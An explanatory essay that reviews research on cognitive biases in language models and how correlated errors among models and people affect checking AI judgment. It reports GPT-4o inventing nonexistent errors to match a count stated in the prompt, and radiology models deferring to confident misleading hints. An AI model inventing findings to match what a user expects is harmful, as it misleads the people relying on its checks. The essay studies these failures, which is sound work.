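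The reversed disposition effect is further evidence that language models don't share a general human attitude to losses. Economists have often used prospect theory to explain the usual effect in humans, because an investor who gambles to escape a loss will hold on to a falling share. A model with human preferences about gains and losses should do the same, but the models Malberg and colleagues tested tended to do the opposite. They may have learned the common advice to cut losses and let profits run.

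Studies also disagree about the effect of model size. Bini and colleagues found that larger models had more human-like preferences, the opposite of what we would expect if limited computation caused those preferences. Knipper and colleagues found that their most capable models made fewer biased choices about gains and losses, with rates of 19% in o4-mini and 59% in Qwen2.5-0.5B. The questions may explain this difference. In the coin game, the gamble has the better average payoff, so a model that can calculate has a reason to choose it. In the question with $1,500 for certain, the average payoffs are equal, so calculating them can't settle the choice and habits learned from people can have more influence.

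The evidence on framing is clearer for questions that have a right answer. In Knipper and colleagues' tests, 40% of Qwen2.5-32B's answers to framing questions were biased, compared with 18% for QwQ-32B, a reasoning model of the same size. They didn't find that reasoning reduced the other biases by a comparable amount. This supports the view that failing to translate between equivalent descriptions is partly a problem of limited computation, and that a preference for sure gains or risky losses needs another explanation.

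When Bini and colleagues told the models to think like a rational investor, rational answers to preference questions rose by only 4 percentage points. For the questions based on prospect theory, they also added a summary of Kahneman and Tversky's findings and a warning to avoid the mistakes it described. Rational answers then fell by 29 points compared with the simple instruction, and human-like answers rose by 20. The researchers attribute this to information overload, but the models may also have imitated the human behaviour described in the summary.

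## Do the models' biases come from human text, from later training or from too little thinking?

If a language model's biases come from the text it first learned from, they should survive changes to later training. Itay Itzhak and colleagues tested this in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* with two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B. OLMo's own instruction data was Tulu-2, a set of dialogues, and T5's was Flan, a set of more than 1,000 language tasks. The researchers trained both models on both datasets, which they call cross-tuning, and ran each pairing three times with different random seeds.

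They scored the resulting models on 32 biases and treated the 32 scores as the coordinates of a point, so that models with similar biases lie close together. Then they measured the average distances between the points:

| How the researchers grouped the models | Distance within a group | Distance between groups |
|---|---|---|
| By base model | 1.18 | 1.33 |
| By instruction data | 1.24 | 1.28 |
| At random | 1.25 | 1.27 |

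Models with different bases were 12% further apart in their biases than models with the same base. The difference was 4% when models were grouped by instruction data and 1% when they were grouped at random. The biases therefore varied more with the base model than with the instruction data, although models with the same base still differed a great deal. Versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had trained showed the same pattern.

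The base models showed no visible bias, though. Belief bias, for example, is judging an argument by whether its conclusion is believable instead of by its logic. On valid arguments, OLMo's base model scored 0.04 and T5's scored −0.03, neither clearly different from zero. After instruction training, OLMo scored −0.32 and T5 scored 0.50. When the researchers swapped the two models' instruction data, most versions of OLMo still scored below zero and most versions of T5 above it. So something in the base model set the direction of the bias, but the bias only appeared after instruction training.

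The models' biases may not come from human text. The two base models learned from different text, but they also differ in design: T5 takes in a whole question at once, while each token in OLMo can draw only on the tokens before it. To isolate the effect of the text, researchers would have to train the same network from scratch on several bodies of text, which Itzhak and colleagues considered too expensive.

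### Errors that lean toward common text

More direct evidence for the influence of text comes from errors that depend on how common a piece of text is. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) predicted such errors from the way language models learn, which is by predicting the next token from the earlier ones (autoregression). A system trained this way should be better at producing likely sentences than unlikely ones, even in tasks where likelihood is irrelevant.

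Decoding a simple cipher is such a task. If someone has moved every letter 13 places along the alphabet, there is only one correct way to move them back. But *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a likely sentence and only 13% when it was an unlikely string of words.

Bayes' rule explains how this can happen. Suppose a model decodes the word "cot" imprecisely, so that the letters fit "cot" only nine times better than "cat". If "cat" is 20 times more common in that position, the odds favour "cat" by 20 to 9, and the model will probably give the wrong answer. A model that decoded each letter perfectly would rule out "cat", however common it was. The error leans toward "cat" because that word is more common in human text, but it happens only because the decoding is imprecise. A bias can therefore come from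 human text and limited computation at once, through the same shrinkage toward a prior that made the teacher underrate the best students.

More careful decoding should then reduce the error. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) tested this with o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. On ciphers, its accuracy still ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely, even though it tended to use more reasoning tokens when the answer was unlikely.

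Earlier models had also done worse on rare versions of common tasks, such as forming an acronym from the second letter of each word instead of the first. The gap almost disappeared in o1, which got 100% of acronyms right in the common version and 99.9% in the rare one, though it used far more tokens on the rare one. The gap returned when the researchers made other tasks harder. For instance, when all the words in a list began with *i*, o1 was better at sorting them into alphabetical order than into reverse alphabetical order. These models are two or more years old, and current ones might show the same effect only on much harder problems.

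### Answering no to both questions

In experiments reported in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025), language models tended to contradict themselves by answering "no" to two opposite questions about the same dilemma. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives the example of being on an important call when your roommate has a serious problem. It is contradictory to answer "no" both when asked whether you would leave the call to help and when asked whether you would stay on the call rather than help.

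The first experiment compared four models from 2024 with 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. In the moral dilemmas, the models had a stronger omission bias than people, usually recommending inaction. In a second experiment, with reworded dilemmas, most models also leaned toward answering "no", so their advice could reverse with the wording. People did not have this bias. Both results appeared again in a third experiment with everyday dilemmas from Reddit.

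To find out where the biases came from, the researchers compared three versions of Llama 3.1: the base model, the chatbot, and Centaur, which other researchers had trained further on data from psychology experiments. Dolan (2025) reports in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice* that only the chatbot had strong omission and yes–no biases. Maximilian Maier told Dolan that these biases came from attempts to make the model behave as its developer and users wanted.

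Centaur is a more useful comparison than the base model. The base model hasn't learned to follow instructions, so it may answer erratically, and erratic answers can average out to no bias. Centaur's further training consisted of answering questions like those in psychology experiments. If the chatbot had copied its omission bias from people, Centaur should have had at least as much.

This complicates the earlier prediction that omission bias is specific to humans because it comes from avoiding blame. Although nobody punishes a chatbot for bad advice, it could have learned the bias from the people who rate its answers, since they may object more to a harmful action it recommended than to harm it failed to prevent. That would also explain why its omission bias is stronger than people's, because training repeatedly rewards whatever raters prefer. But the evidence on where the bias comes from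 covers only one family of models, and the experiment didn't separate the effect of human ratings from that of the rest of the chatbot's training.

This is also consistent with the cross-tuning result, because Itzhak and colleagues swapped instruction data, which is only one part of what turns a base model into a chatbot. They also found that biases mostly emerged during later training, and asked why different models developed different biases.

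Later training can also remove errors. *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (2022) found that ChatGPT models avoided most of the intuitive mistakes that earlier models had made, even when told to give the shortest possible answer.

The chat format may affect the size of a bias. Weerasekara, Kamarthi and Isaacs (2026), in *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, found that putting a neutral user message before a question increased the measured bias in seven of eight models. In Llama-3.1-8B it rose from 0.35 to 0.44. The exception was Claude 3.5 Haiku, where it fell from 0.39 to 0.29. The researchers attribute these changes to the training that turns models into assistants, but this is a guess because they didn't test base models.

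### What a leaning toward "no" consists of

*Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models leaned toward answering "no", whether it meant agreement or disagreement. In English, replacing the neutral labels A and B with "yes" and "no" increased the number of answers equivalent to "no" by 31% to 203%.

Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, separated three possible causes of yes-no bias in ten newer models, using 20 moral dilemmas and 1.35 million answers. A model's "no" could come from a preference for the word, for its position in the question, or for rejecting whatever the question proposes. Huang varied the order of the options and whether the question asked about approving or opposing, and in some trials replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels. On a scale from −1 to 1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had a bias of −0.91, of which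 −0.70 came from the word "no" and −0.21 from a preference for the last option. It had no clear preference for rejecting proposals.

GPT-5.6 Luna without reasoning had almost the opposite problem. Its answers barely depended on the words "yes" and "no", with a bias of −0.08, so it would have passed the usual test. But with neutral labels, it had a bias of +0.42 toward affirming whatever the question proposed.

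Biases of this kind are unlikely to come straight from human judgment, since people in the earlier experiments did not share the leaning toward "no". They also vary between models from the same company, and Sonnet 5, a successor to Sonnet 4.5, leaned slightly toward "yes". Later training could explain this variation, but the companies may also have changed the text or the network between versions, and Huang's experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

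### Thirty scenarios with more and less reasoning

In *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, Kraishan (2026) tested whether language models become less biased when they reason longer. The study used 30 management scenarios from Malberg and colleagues' collection, five for each of six biases. Its seven models were Claude Haiku 4.5 with and without reasoning, GPT-5.1, DeepSeek's R1 and V3, and the thinking and instruction-following versions of Qwen3.

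Each model chose an option on a numbered scale, ten times with the feature that should trigger the bias and ten times without it. The score for a scenario was

$$s = k\,\frac{\mu_T - \mu_C}{n - 1}$$

where $\mu_T$ and $\mu_C$ are the average option numbers with and without the trigger, and $n$ is the number of options. The sign $k$ is 1 or −1, chosen so that a positive score means a shift in the human direction. An anchor that moves the average choice from option 5 to option 6.6 on an 11-option scale gives a score of 0.16.

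Kraishan repeated the scenarios with limits of 0, 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 reasoning tokens, which took 12,350 calls to the models in total. But raising the limit often had little effect on how many tokens the models used:

| Average tokens used | Limit of 1,024 | Limit of 4,096 | Limit of 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 437 | 575 | 620 |
| GPT-5.1 | 116 | 118 | 118 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,555 | 1,605 | 1,617 |
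| Qwen3, thinking version | 1,321 | 1,440 | 1,436 |

The service that relayed the requests gave GPT-5.1 nearly the same setting for all three reasoning limits, and R1 and Qwen3 often exceeded the lowest limit. Reasoning can't be turned off in R1 or the thinking version of Qwen3, so Kraishan compared them with V3 and the other version of Qwen3. Only the Claude and GPT-5.1 comparisons use the same model weights with reasoning on and off.

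Reasoning did not reduce the biases. The average bias score, ignoring direction, was 0.031 higher in the reasoning versions, with a 95% interval from −0.010 to 0.074. The non-reasoning models in three of the four families averaged between 0.24 and 0.29, so even the low end of the interval, a drop of 0.010, would be a very small overall improvement. Kraishan also checked whether bias fell as each model used more tokens, and found no reliable decline in any model and a slight rise in GPT-5.1.

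One weakness of this measure is that it never averages out to zero. A model that chose at random from 11 options would score about 0.11, because ten answers with the trigger and ten without would usually have slightly different averages. Some of the bias that reasoning failed to remove may therefore be random variation. The scores that keep their direction don't have this problem:

| Bias | Average score | 95% interval |
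|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | +0.163 | +0.111 to +0.215 |
| Availability | −0.035 | −0.068 to +0.005 |
| Escalation of commitment (sunk cost) | −0.070 | −0.119 to −0.031 |
| Confirmation bias | −0.139 | −0.249 to −0.043 |
| Framing | −0.336 | −0.403 to −0.245 |
| Loss aversion | −0.586 | −0.914 to +0.031 |

Only anchoring went in the same direction as in humans. Framing was reliably reversed, and the other results were not statistically significant after Kraishan corrected for the number of biases tested.

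The reversal of framing is surprising, because Malberg and colleagues found an average framing score of +0.41 with scenarios from the same collection. Kraishan suggests that the newer models, the repeated sampling or the choice of scenarios could explain the difference. Kraishan argues that the choice of scenarios alone wouldn't make all seven models lean the same way, but it could if the five scenarios are unusual, because every model may respond to the same unusual feature. Malberg and colleagues wrote 200 scenarios for each bias, so running the seven models on the remaining framing scenarios would show whether the choice of scenarios explains the difference.

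If the reversal is real, the models can't simply have copied how people respond to frames. Kraishan suggests that training models to give rational answers has pushed them past neutral to the opposite bias. Kraishan also raises a simpler possible explanation for the loss aversion result. A model that always picked the option with the best average payoff would appear to have the opposite of loss aversion in these scenarios. No one has tested either idea directly yet.

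### Why other reasoning models anchored less

Kraishan's result for anchoring seems to conflict with the earlier findings that reasoning models anchored less in price negotiations and that one of them, Qwen3-235B, was mostly unaffected by a slot machine's number. But those experiments compared different models, and reasoning models may also differ from others in size, knowledge and the rest of their training.

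The kind of anchor also matters. In an example from Malberg and colleagues' collection, a manager is asked "Do you intend to allocate more than 74% for this purpose?" and then chooses an allocation. The manager has no right answer to look up, and the question makes 74% seem like a normal amount to consider, so a model that thinks longer still has little reason to ignore it. Reasoning may help more with a slot machine's number, which a model can recognise as irrelevant. Qwen3-235B's results fit this account, since it still anchored on many comparison questions.

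In another condition, Kraishan told the models to restate every number in the prompt before answering. Anchoring fell in all five scenarios, but only by 0.015 on average, less than a tenth of its size. With five scenarios, the fall was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.057).

### Tasks where thinking makes answers worse

More thinking can also increase errors. In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) collected six kinds of task on which psychologists had found that people do worse when they put their thoughts into words. In one, people see strings of letters that follow hidden rules, then judge whether new strings follow the same rules. People can often do this without being able to state the rules, and in some studies deliberately looking for the rules made them less accurate.

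The researchers created 4,400 problems of this kind and gave them to several models, with and without an instruction to reason step by step. Random guessing would get about half of them right. GPT-4o got 87.5% right when it answered directly and 64.4% when it reasoned first. On a set of 440 problems, o1-preview got 57.7% right, compared with 94.0% for GPT-4o answering directly. Other models' accuracy dropped less, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's hardly changed.

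Reasoning also made all six models less accurate at recognising a face among similar ones. Words like "brown hair" and "middle-aged" don't help when every candidate fits them. In the third task, the models had to learn labels that mostly followed a simple rule but had exceptions, and reasoning made them take up to 331% more rounds. A reasoner who looks for a general rule keeps returning to the simple one despite its exceptions.

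On the other three kinds of task, reasoning did not consistently hurt the models. People choose badly when they deliberate over options with many features, possibly because they can't keep all the features in mind. Models can reread the features, and reasoning improved their choices. This supports Thomas Griffiths's argument that machines should share human errors only where they share the limits behind them. In the first three tasks, the shared limit seems to be that language expresses some patterns poorly, however much of it a reasoner produces.

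Two later papers found similar results. *BrainBench* (2026) found that extended thinking helped models work out what someone meant in a social situation, but hurt on some physics questions where their first answer had been right. In *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026), models more often failed questions about other people's beliefs when they reasoned for longer. That correlation could arise because models think longer about harder questions, but limiting the number of reasoning tokens improved their accuracy, which is better evidence that the extra reasoning did harm.

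Reasoning can even strengthen a model's bias towards an option because of its position, which has nothing to do with the question's content. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) measured this bias in four small models. With step-by-step reasoning, the estimated bias rose from 0.2–0.7 to 1.5–2.6 in three of them and changed direction in the fourth, from 0.3 to −1.1. The models' choices also generally became more consistent, so part of the increase may come from models following an existing bias more regularly.

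One reason for such results is that a model may begin with an answer and then argue for it. Wan, Jia and Li (2025), in *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, estimated models' beliefs from the probabilities of their direct answers. These beliefs skewed both the models' written reasoning and how they used it to reach a final answer. Suppose a model gives an option a 60% chance of being right, writes an argument for it, and then treats the argument as independent evidence that doubles the option's odds. Its confidence rises to 75%, although the argument added no new evidence. A person who reasons this way will also become surer of their first impression the longer they think.

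### Did the models spend their tokens on the error?

Resource rationality predicts that a bias caused by stopping early will shrink when the agent takes more of the steps that reduce it. If every 100 reasoning tokens removed 20% of an anchor's remaining pull, the anchor would have kept 38% of its pull on Claude Haiku 4.5 after 437 tokens and 25% after 620. A drop that large should have been noticeable even with five scenarios, but Kraishan found no reliable trend in anchoring. The theory could still be right about anchoring if the tokens did something other than adjust the estimate.

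*Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) had four models judge claims from different sources, with reasoning switched on and off. In both modes, claims with worthless numbers influenced the models almost as much as claims backed by sound methods. The models could have used the extra tokens to check the numbers, but reasoning did not make them less susceptible.

Models may also do almost no reasoning when researchers think they are doing a lot. Huang found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 used no reasoning tokens in 96.5% of calls at its low setting. With a budget of 8,000 tokens, it used seven or fewer in half of its answers. At its maximum setting, it typically used 656. Its preference for the last option then shrank from −0.13 to −0.02, but its preference for one of the answer words did not clearly change. In Sonnet 4.5, reasoning reduced the combined bias by 0.70. In Luna, the bias toward affirming the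 proposal fell from 0.42 to 0.22 as the reasoning setting increased.

This makes sense if a model uses its tokens on whatever its training rewarded. Developers usually train reasoning on problems with answers they can check, such as mathematics and code, where careful calculation helps. A question about a manager's budget has no such answer, so a model may never have learned to check where the 74% came from. On ciphers, o1 used more tokens on the harder cases and did far better than earlier models. The reasoning model in Knipper and colleagues' tests also made far fewer framing errors on questions where a simple conversion gives the answer.

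Most of the biases Kraishan measured are also poor tests of the theory, which doesn't predict the direction of framing or loss aversion. It does predict that models will depend less on wording when they reason more, but Kraishan's framing scores showed no reliable decline with more tokens. The prediction failed if the models tried to convert one wording into the other, but each prompt contained only one wording and gave them no reason to look for another.

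The flat results count against the idea that these models anchor because they run out of reasoning steps, though they don't refute resource rationality. The results fit better with the idea that the models treat the anchor as a hint. A defender can reply that the models used their tokens on something else. Without evidence from what the models wrote, that reply would excuse any failed prediction, just as a theorist can fit any leftover error by assuming the right penalty for thinking.

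In *CogBias*, a set of tests, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that warning three models about bias made them much less likely to pick the first option, but made their answers to judgment problems such as anchoring slightly worse. A better experiment than telling models to try harder would control the number of steps they take. Researchers could ask a model about an invented town, as in the test proposed earlier, and have it write down an estimate after seeing a random anchor, then revise the estimate a fixed number of times using the evidence in the prompt. If stopping early causes anchoring, each revision should remove part of the anchor's remaining effect. If the estimates have not moved after ten revisions, a lack of steps did not cause the anchoring.

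## What does this mean for trusting AI judgment?

People who rely on a model need to know whether a second judge would catch its biases, whatever their cause. If a doctor and a language model both neglect base rates, they will often agree on the same wrong diagnosis, and their agreement will make it look better supported than it is. If only one does, they will disagree, which gives someone a reason to check.

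### What a second opinion is worth

Suppose $n$ judges estimate the same quantity. Each judge's error consists of a constant bias $b$, which they all share, and a part that varies from case to case with variance $\sigma^2$. If the varying parts have a correlation of $r$ between any two judges, the mean squared error of the judges' average is

$$b^2 + \sigma^2\left(r + \frac{1-r}{n}\right)$$

With ten independent judges, $r$ is 0 and averaging leaves 10% of the variance. If $r$ is 0.6, averaging ten judges leaves 64%, and even averaging a thousand would leave 60%. Averaging does not reduce the bias $b$. If the same anchor makes all ten judges guess 5 points too high, their average will also be 5 points too high.

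Dividing one judge's variance by the variance of the average gives the number of independent judges that the panel is worth:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\,r}$$

Ten judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.6 are equivalent to 1.6 independent judges. This number leaves out any constant bias they share. If all ten judges average 5 points too high in every case, and their scores vary independently around that average, the correlation is 0 and the formula gives ten independent judges. The shared bias can be detected only by comparing their scores with the right answers.

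### Different companies, similar mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions with four options. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. Mistakes in the answer key could explain some of this, since models that gave the correct answer would all be marked wrong for the same choice.

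Three newer papers measured how often models err together when they act as judges. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) had models pick the better of two responses. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 judge set-ups, some sharing a model family, to check labels for online shopping.

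| Panel | Average error correlation | Worth in independent judges |
|---|---|---|
| Five small open models with two prompts each (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Nine models from seven families (Kohli) | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| 21 judge set-ups (*SynthAVE*) | 0.36 | 2.6 |

The three leading models in the second row were right 91–93% of the time, but they all made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. When Kohli's nine judges were unanimous, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges with the same individual accuracy.

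A panel can still be useful. The one in *SynthAVE* beat each of its members. But Kohli's was no better than its best member, and in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026) a vote among 15 models got 84.3% of questions right, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Picking the best model requires questions with known answers, though, and a vote may be safer for someone who doesn't have them.

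Adding weaker judges can make a panel more independent without making it more accurate. When Hossain and colleagues added five small models to a panel of six leading ones, the panel went from being equivalent to 1.9 independent judges to 3.8. The larger panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for a panel of only GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5.

Some reported correlations are too high because of how researchers define an error. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) found a correlation of 0.77 between three older models' errors on 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Everyone's forecast is therefore too low when the event happens and too high when it doesn't. Two forecasters who knew nothing and always gave numbers close to 50% would have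 errors that correlate at close to 1.

### Do people catch what models miss?

AI models share some mistakes with people, and more with each other. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected answers to 3,957 questions on matters such as factual claims, deception and unsafe actions by AI agents. Groups of three people got 62.5% right by vote, and a Claude Sonnet model got 65.3%. The group and the model were both wrong on the same 22% of questions, compared with the 13% expected if their errors were independent. Errors had an average correlation of 0.41 between people and a model, and 0.60 between the Sonnet model and a Gemini model. If two equally accurate judges averaged their estimates, a correlation of 0.60 would leave 80% of a single judge's error variance, and a correlation of 0.41 would leave just over 70%.

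Someone who always knew whether to trust the people or the Sonnet model would have been right on 78% of the questions. The researchers deliberately chose tasks on which both make mistakes, so the room for improvement may be smaller on other tasks.

The gap was wider in *Can You Trust What You See* (2026), which tested how well people and four models could spot synthetic images presented as legal evidence. The models tended to be right and wrong on the same images, with correlations of 0.66 to 0.84, while correlations between people and any one model were only 0.26 to 0.34. But in everyday reasoning problems, *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) found that changing a single word could cause both people and models to make mistakes. How well a person can check a model therefore depends on the task.

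People also become worse at catching a model's mistakes once they have seen its suggestions. Without help, Shi and colleagues' raters correctly answered 36.7% of the questions that the Sonnet model got wrong. When they saw up to three suggested answers with reasons, the figure fell to 20.6%. Their overall accuracy hardly changed, because they did better where the model was right. The comparison is observational, so other differences between the conditions may explain part of the drop.

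### When the prompt contains a number or an opinion

A model's judgment can also lose its independence when the prompt includes an earlier score. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, from August 2026, reports an experiment in which eight models marked 20 texts from 0 to 5. Some prompts described the text as a revision and gave an earlier score, which the researchers drew at random from below the pass mark of 4. This lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's average mark by 0.71 points and GPT-4.1's by 0.41, but barely changed Llama-3.1-8B's. The share of texts that Claude passed fell by 22 percentage points.

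The size of the earlier score didn't always matter. When GPT-4.1 marked one piece of creative writing, any earlier score from 1.0 to 3.9 changed its mark from a probable 5 to a 4. This doesn't look like adjustment from the anchor in a fixed number of steps, because a more distant anchor should then change the mark more. On a summary, however, GPT-4.1's mark rose by about 0.27 for each extra point in the earlier score.

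The researchers also used 441 messages that an older classifier had sorted into three categories, about half of them correctly. GPT-4.1 corrected 48 of the classifier's 222 errors when it didn't see the classifier's label, but only 25 when it did. On messages the classifier had sorted correctly, showing GPT-4.1 a wrong label instead cut its accuracy from 76% to 68%.

These results don't establish that showing the classifier's labels would lower overall accuracy. A label that is right half the time among three options is useful evidence, and the experiment didn't measure how much the correct labels would have helped. But if a second grader is meant to catch the first one's errors, showing it the first one's answers defeats the purpose.

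*Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* (Yang, 2026) reports a more extreme case in proofreading. Six models were given 123 passages, each containing three to seven errors. One prompt overstated the number of errors by two, and another understated it by two. Between the two prompts, the four GPT and Claude models' counts moved by 82–94% of the four-error difference in the stated numbers, while the two Gemini models' counts hardly moved. In one passage with four errors, GPT-4o found one of them and reported five that didn't exist, for a total of six, the number the prompt had stated.

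The models may just have been following the prompt's instruction to find exactly that many errors. Either way, the user learns little from their count beyond what was already in the prompt. In a related test, stating the true number raised a score for matching the count by 0.22 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, but a score for making the right corrections by only 0.04.

Prompts can also contain someone's opinion. A study described in RSNA's *Cognitive Biases Can Mislead Radiology LLMs* tested ten models on 400 four-option questions in the style of a radiology exam, half of them with images. The researchers added a confident, expert-sounding statement, a suggestion that the more sophisticated answer was better, or a striking but misleading fact.

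| Prompt | Text questions right | Image questions right |
|---|---|---|
| No addition | 84.8% | 59.5% |
| Confident statement | 63.7% | 14.6% |
| Hint to prefer the sophisticated answer | 74.7% | 15.1% |
| Misleading fact | 80.4% | 19.9% |

With all three additions, the models got fewer than 25% of the image questions right, which is worse than guessing, so they must have been following the misleading text. Some deference to a confident colleague is reasonable, since they are often right, but a radiologist who mentions a suspicion and hears the model confirm it may not have received a second opinion.

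### Level with professional forecasters

Models that are easy to mislead can still judge well on average. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that ten professional forecasters on the platform Metaculus beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.935). A year earlier, the gap was about 20 points. Forecasting Research's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reaches a similar conclusion about people with exceptional forecasting records, although it has to extrapolate from those people's 2024 predictions.

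This is compatible with the radiology results, because forecasting questions don't normally include a confident wrong answer. We can use a model's overall accuracy to judge how far to trust it on questions like the ones in the test, asked in the same way, but not to predict what happens when a user adds a hunch.

We also can't tell from the near tie whether the two teams missed the same questions. If their errors had a correlation of 0.4, averaging their forecasts would leave 70% of the error variance. If the correlation were 0.9, it would leave 95%, and the average would hardly improve on either team. Adding more bots didn't help, as a team of all 274 trailed the professionals by 12 points. But most of those bots were weaker than the top ten, so the gap alone doesn't prove that their errors were correlated.

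### Which remedies work?

Leaving out irrelevant information is the best-supported remedy, because the experiments' control conditions already show what happens without it. The grading paper and Yang both recommend it. But someone has to know what is irrelevant, and leaving out useful evidence would make the model less accurate. Where an earlier score might be informative, the model can give its own mark before it sees that score. None of this helps with a bias that doesn't come from the prompt. GPT-5.4 still reported 7.3 too many errors per passage when it had no number to follow.

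Asking the same question in several frames can expose an answer that depends on the wording. If a model answers "no" both to leaving a call and to staying on it, the user knows not to rely on either answer. Averaging the answers is less dependable. It worked in Yang's experiment, where GPT-4o's count was on average 2.00 too high after the high number and 1.74 too low after the low one. Averaging the two left the count only 0.13 too high, compared with 1.24 when the prompt gave no number. But it worked because Yang had placed the two numbers equally far from the truth, which a user who doesn't know the truth can't do.

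Rewording a question also does little to reduce errors that the wording didn't cause. When Kohli reworded the prompt for all nine judges, the panel was still equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. In *SynthAVE*, the correlation between judges' errors was 0.53 within the same family and 0.34 across families, so adding a judge from a new family helps more than changing the prompt.

Separate elicitation means collecting judgments so that one doesn't influence another. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and Von Der Wense, 2026) reports that six open models gave up to 26% higher confidence to their own answers than to identical answers from a user. Presenting a model's answer as the user's made the model's stated confidence more accurate. Separating questions doesn't always help, since in Jhang's experiments it slightly raised models' estimates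 for conjunctions relative to their parts.

For people who check a model, separate elicitation means writing down their own answer before they see the model's. Shi and colleagues' results support this, but they also found that keeping the answers independent isn't enough. They tried many methods of choosing between the human's answer and the model's, mostly based on how confident each was. Even the best method for each set-up did 0.3 points worse on average than always using whichever source was more accurate overall. A model's certainty gives some indication of whether an anchor has moved it, but didn't reliably identify the questions on which a person should overrule the model.

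Another approach is to prompt the model so that its errors differ from people's. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, studied forecasts of the results of 43 survey experiments, where a model's errors had a correlation of 0.22 with people's. Telling the model to take a contrarian view changed the correlation to −0.34 but increased the model's squared error by 23%. Combining its forecasts with people's then reduced people's error by about 6%, compared with 3% for the ordinary prompt. The correlation became negative in only this one of the tested combinations of prompt and task.

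Warning models about a bias has had mixed results. When GPT-4.1 marked a summary, an earlier score lowered its mark by 0.43 points without a warning to ignore earlier scores and by 0.46 with one. When it sorted messages, the same warning removed the average loss of accuracy. In the radiology study, telling models to look for misleading cues raised accuracy by 5.6 points on text questions and 15.8 on image questions. Showing them an example of the mistake raised it by 4.0 points on text questions and 24.9 on image questions. If these are averages over the three misleading prompts, each remedy recovered between a third and three-fifths of the accuracy the models had lost. Longer reasoning is no more dependable. Asking Kohli's judges to reason step by step raised the correlation between their errors from 0.39 to 0.46.

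### Does a sensible bias deserve less trust?

Some biases may result from a model making the best use of its limited computation. In *Cognitive bias in large language models*, Thorstad argues for cautious optimism about how biased current models are, but also for being willing to admit that some of their biases are real and should be reduced. In a summary for Vanderbilt University's Robert Penn Warren Center, Thorstad explains that optimists may argue that an alleged bias doesn't exist, is badly defined, or is desirable when properly understood. Thorstad adds that a theory of bounded rationality can still accept that some well-evidenced biases are harmful.

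The optimistic part has some support, since a test that counts moving an estimate toward a reliable source's number as bias makes a model look more biased than it is. We also shouldn't reject a model for missing a standard that no system with its resources could meet. If every available alternative has the same limits, the model's bias is no reason to choose one of them instead.

But a bias can be reasonable even when we shouldn't act on the answer. A model that stops early may be adequate for choosing a film but dangerous for choosing a drug dose, because the best trade-off between accuracy and computation depends on how much an error matters. The developer sets that trade-off before anyone knows what a particular user will ask. In the earlier anchoring example, the best stopping point left more than 9 units of error, but it would leave less than 1 for a user whose errors mattered ten times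 as much.

More thinking, which a defender might recommend to such a user, would help if the bias came from stopping early and the model used the extra computation to keep adjusting. Kraishan's results give little reason to expect that. A user can't use extra computation to remove a bias that training has fixed in the weights, even if that bias was a good compromise for the average user.

A bias that makes sense for one judge can also cause errors when a panel's estimates are averaged. Suppose ten teachers each give a different test to a student whose true ability is 3. Each sensibly halves the score, as in the earlier example, so their estimates average about 1.5. Averaging doesn't correct the bias because each teacher has shrunk the score as if there were no other tests. Someone who averaged the raw scores first would need to shrink the result by only an eleventh, to about 2.7.
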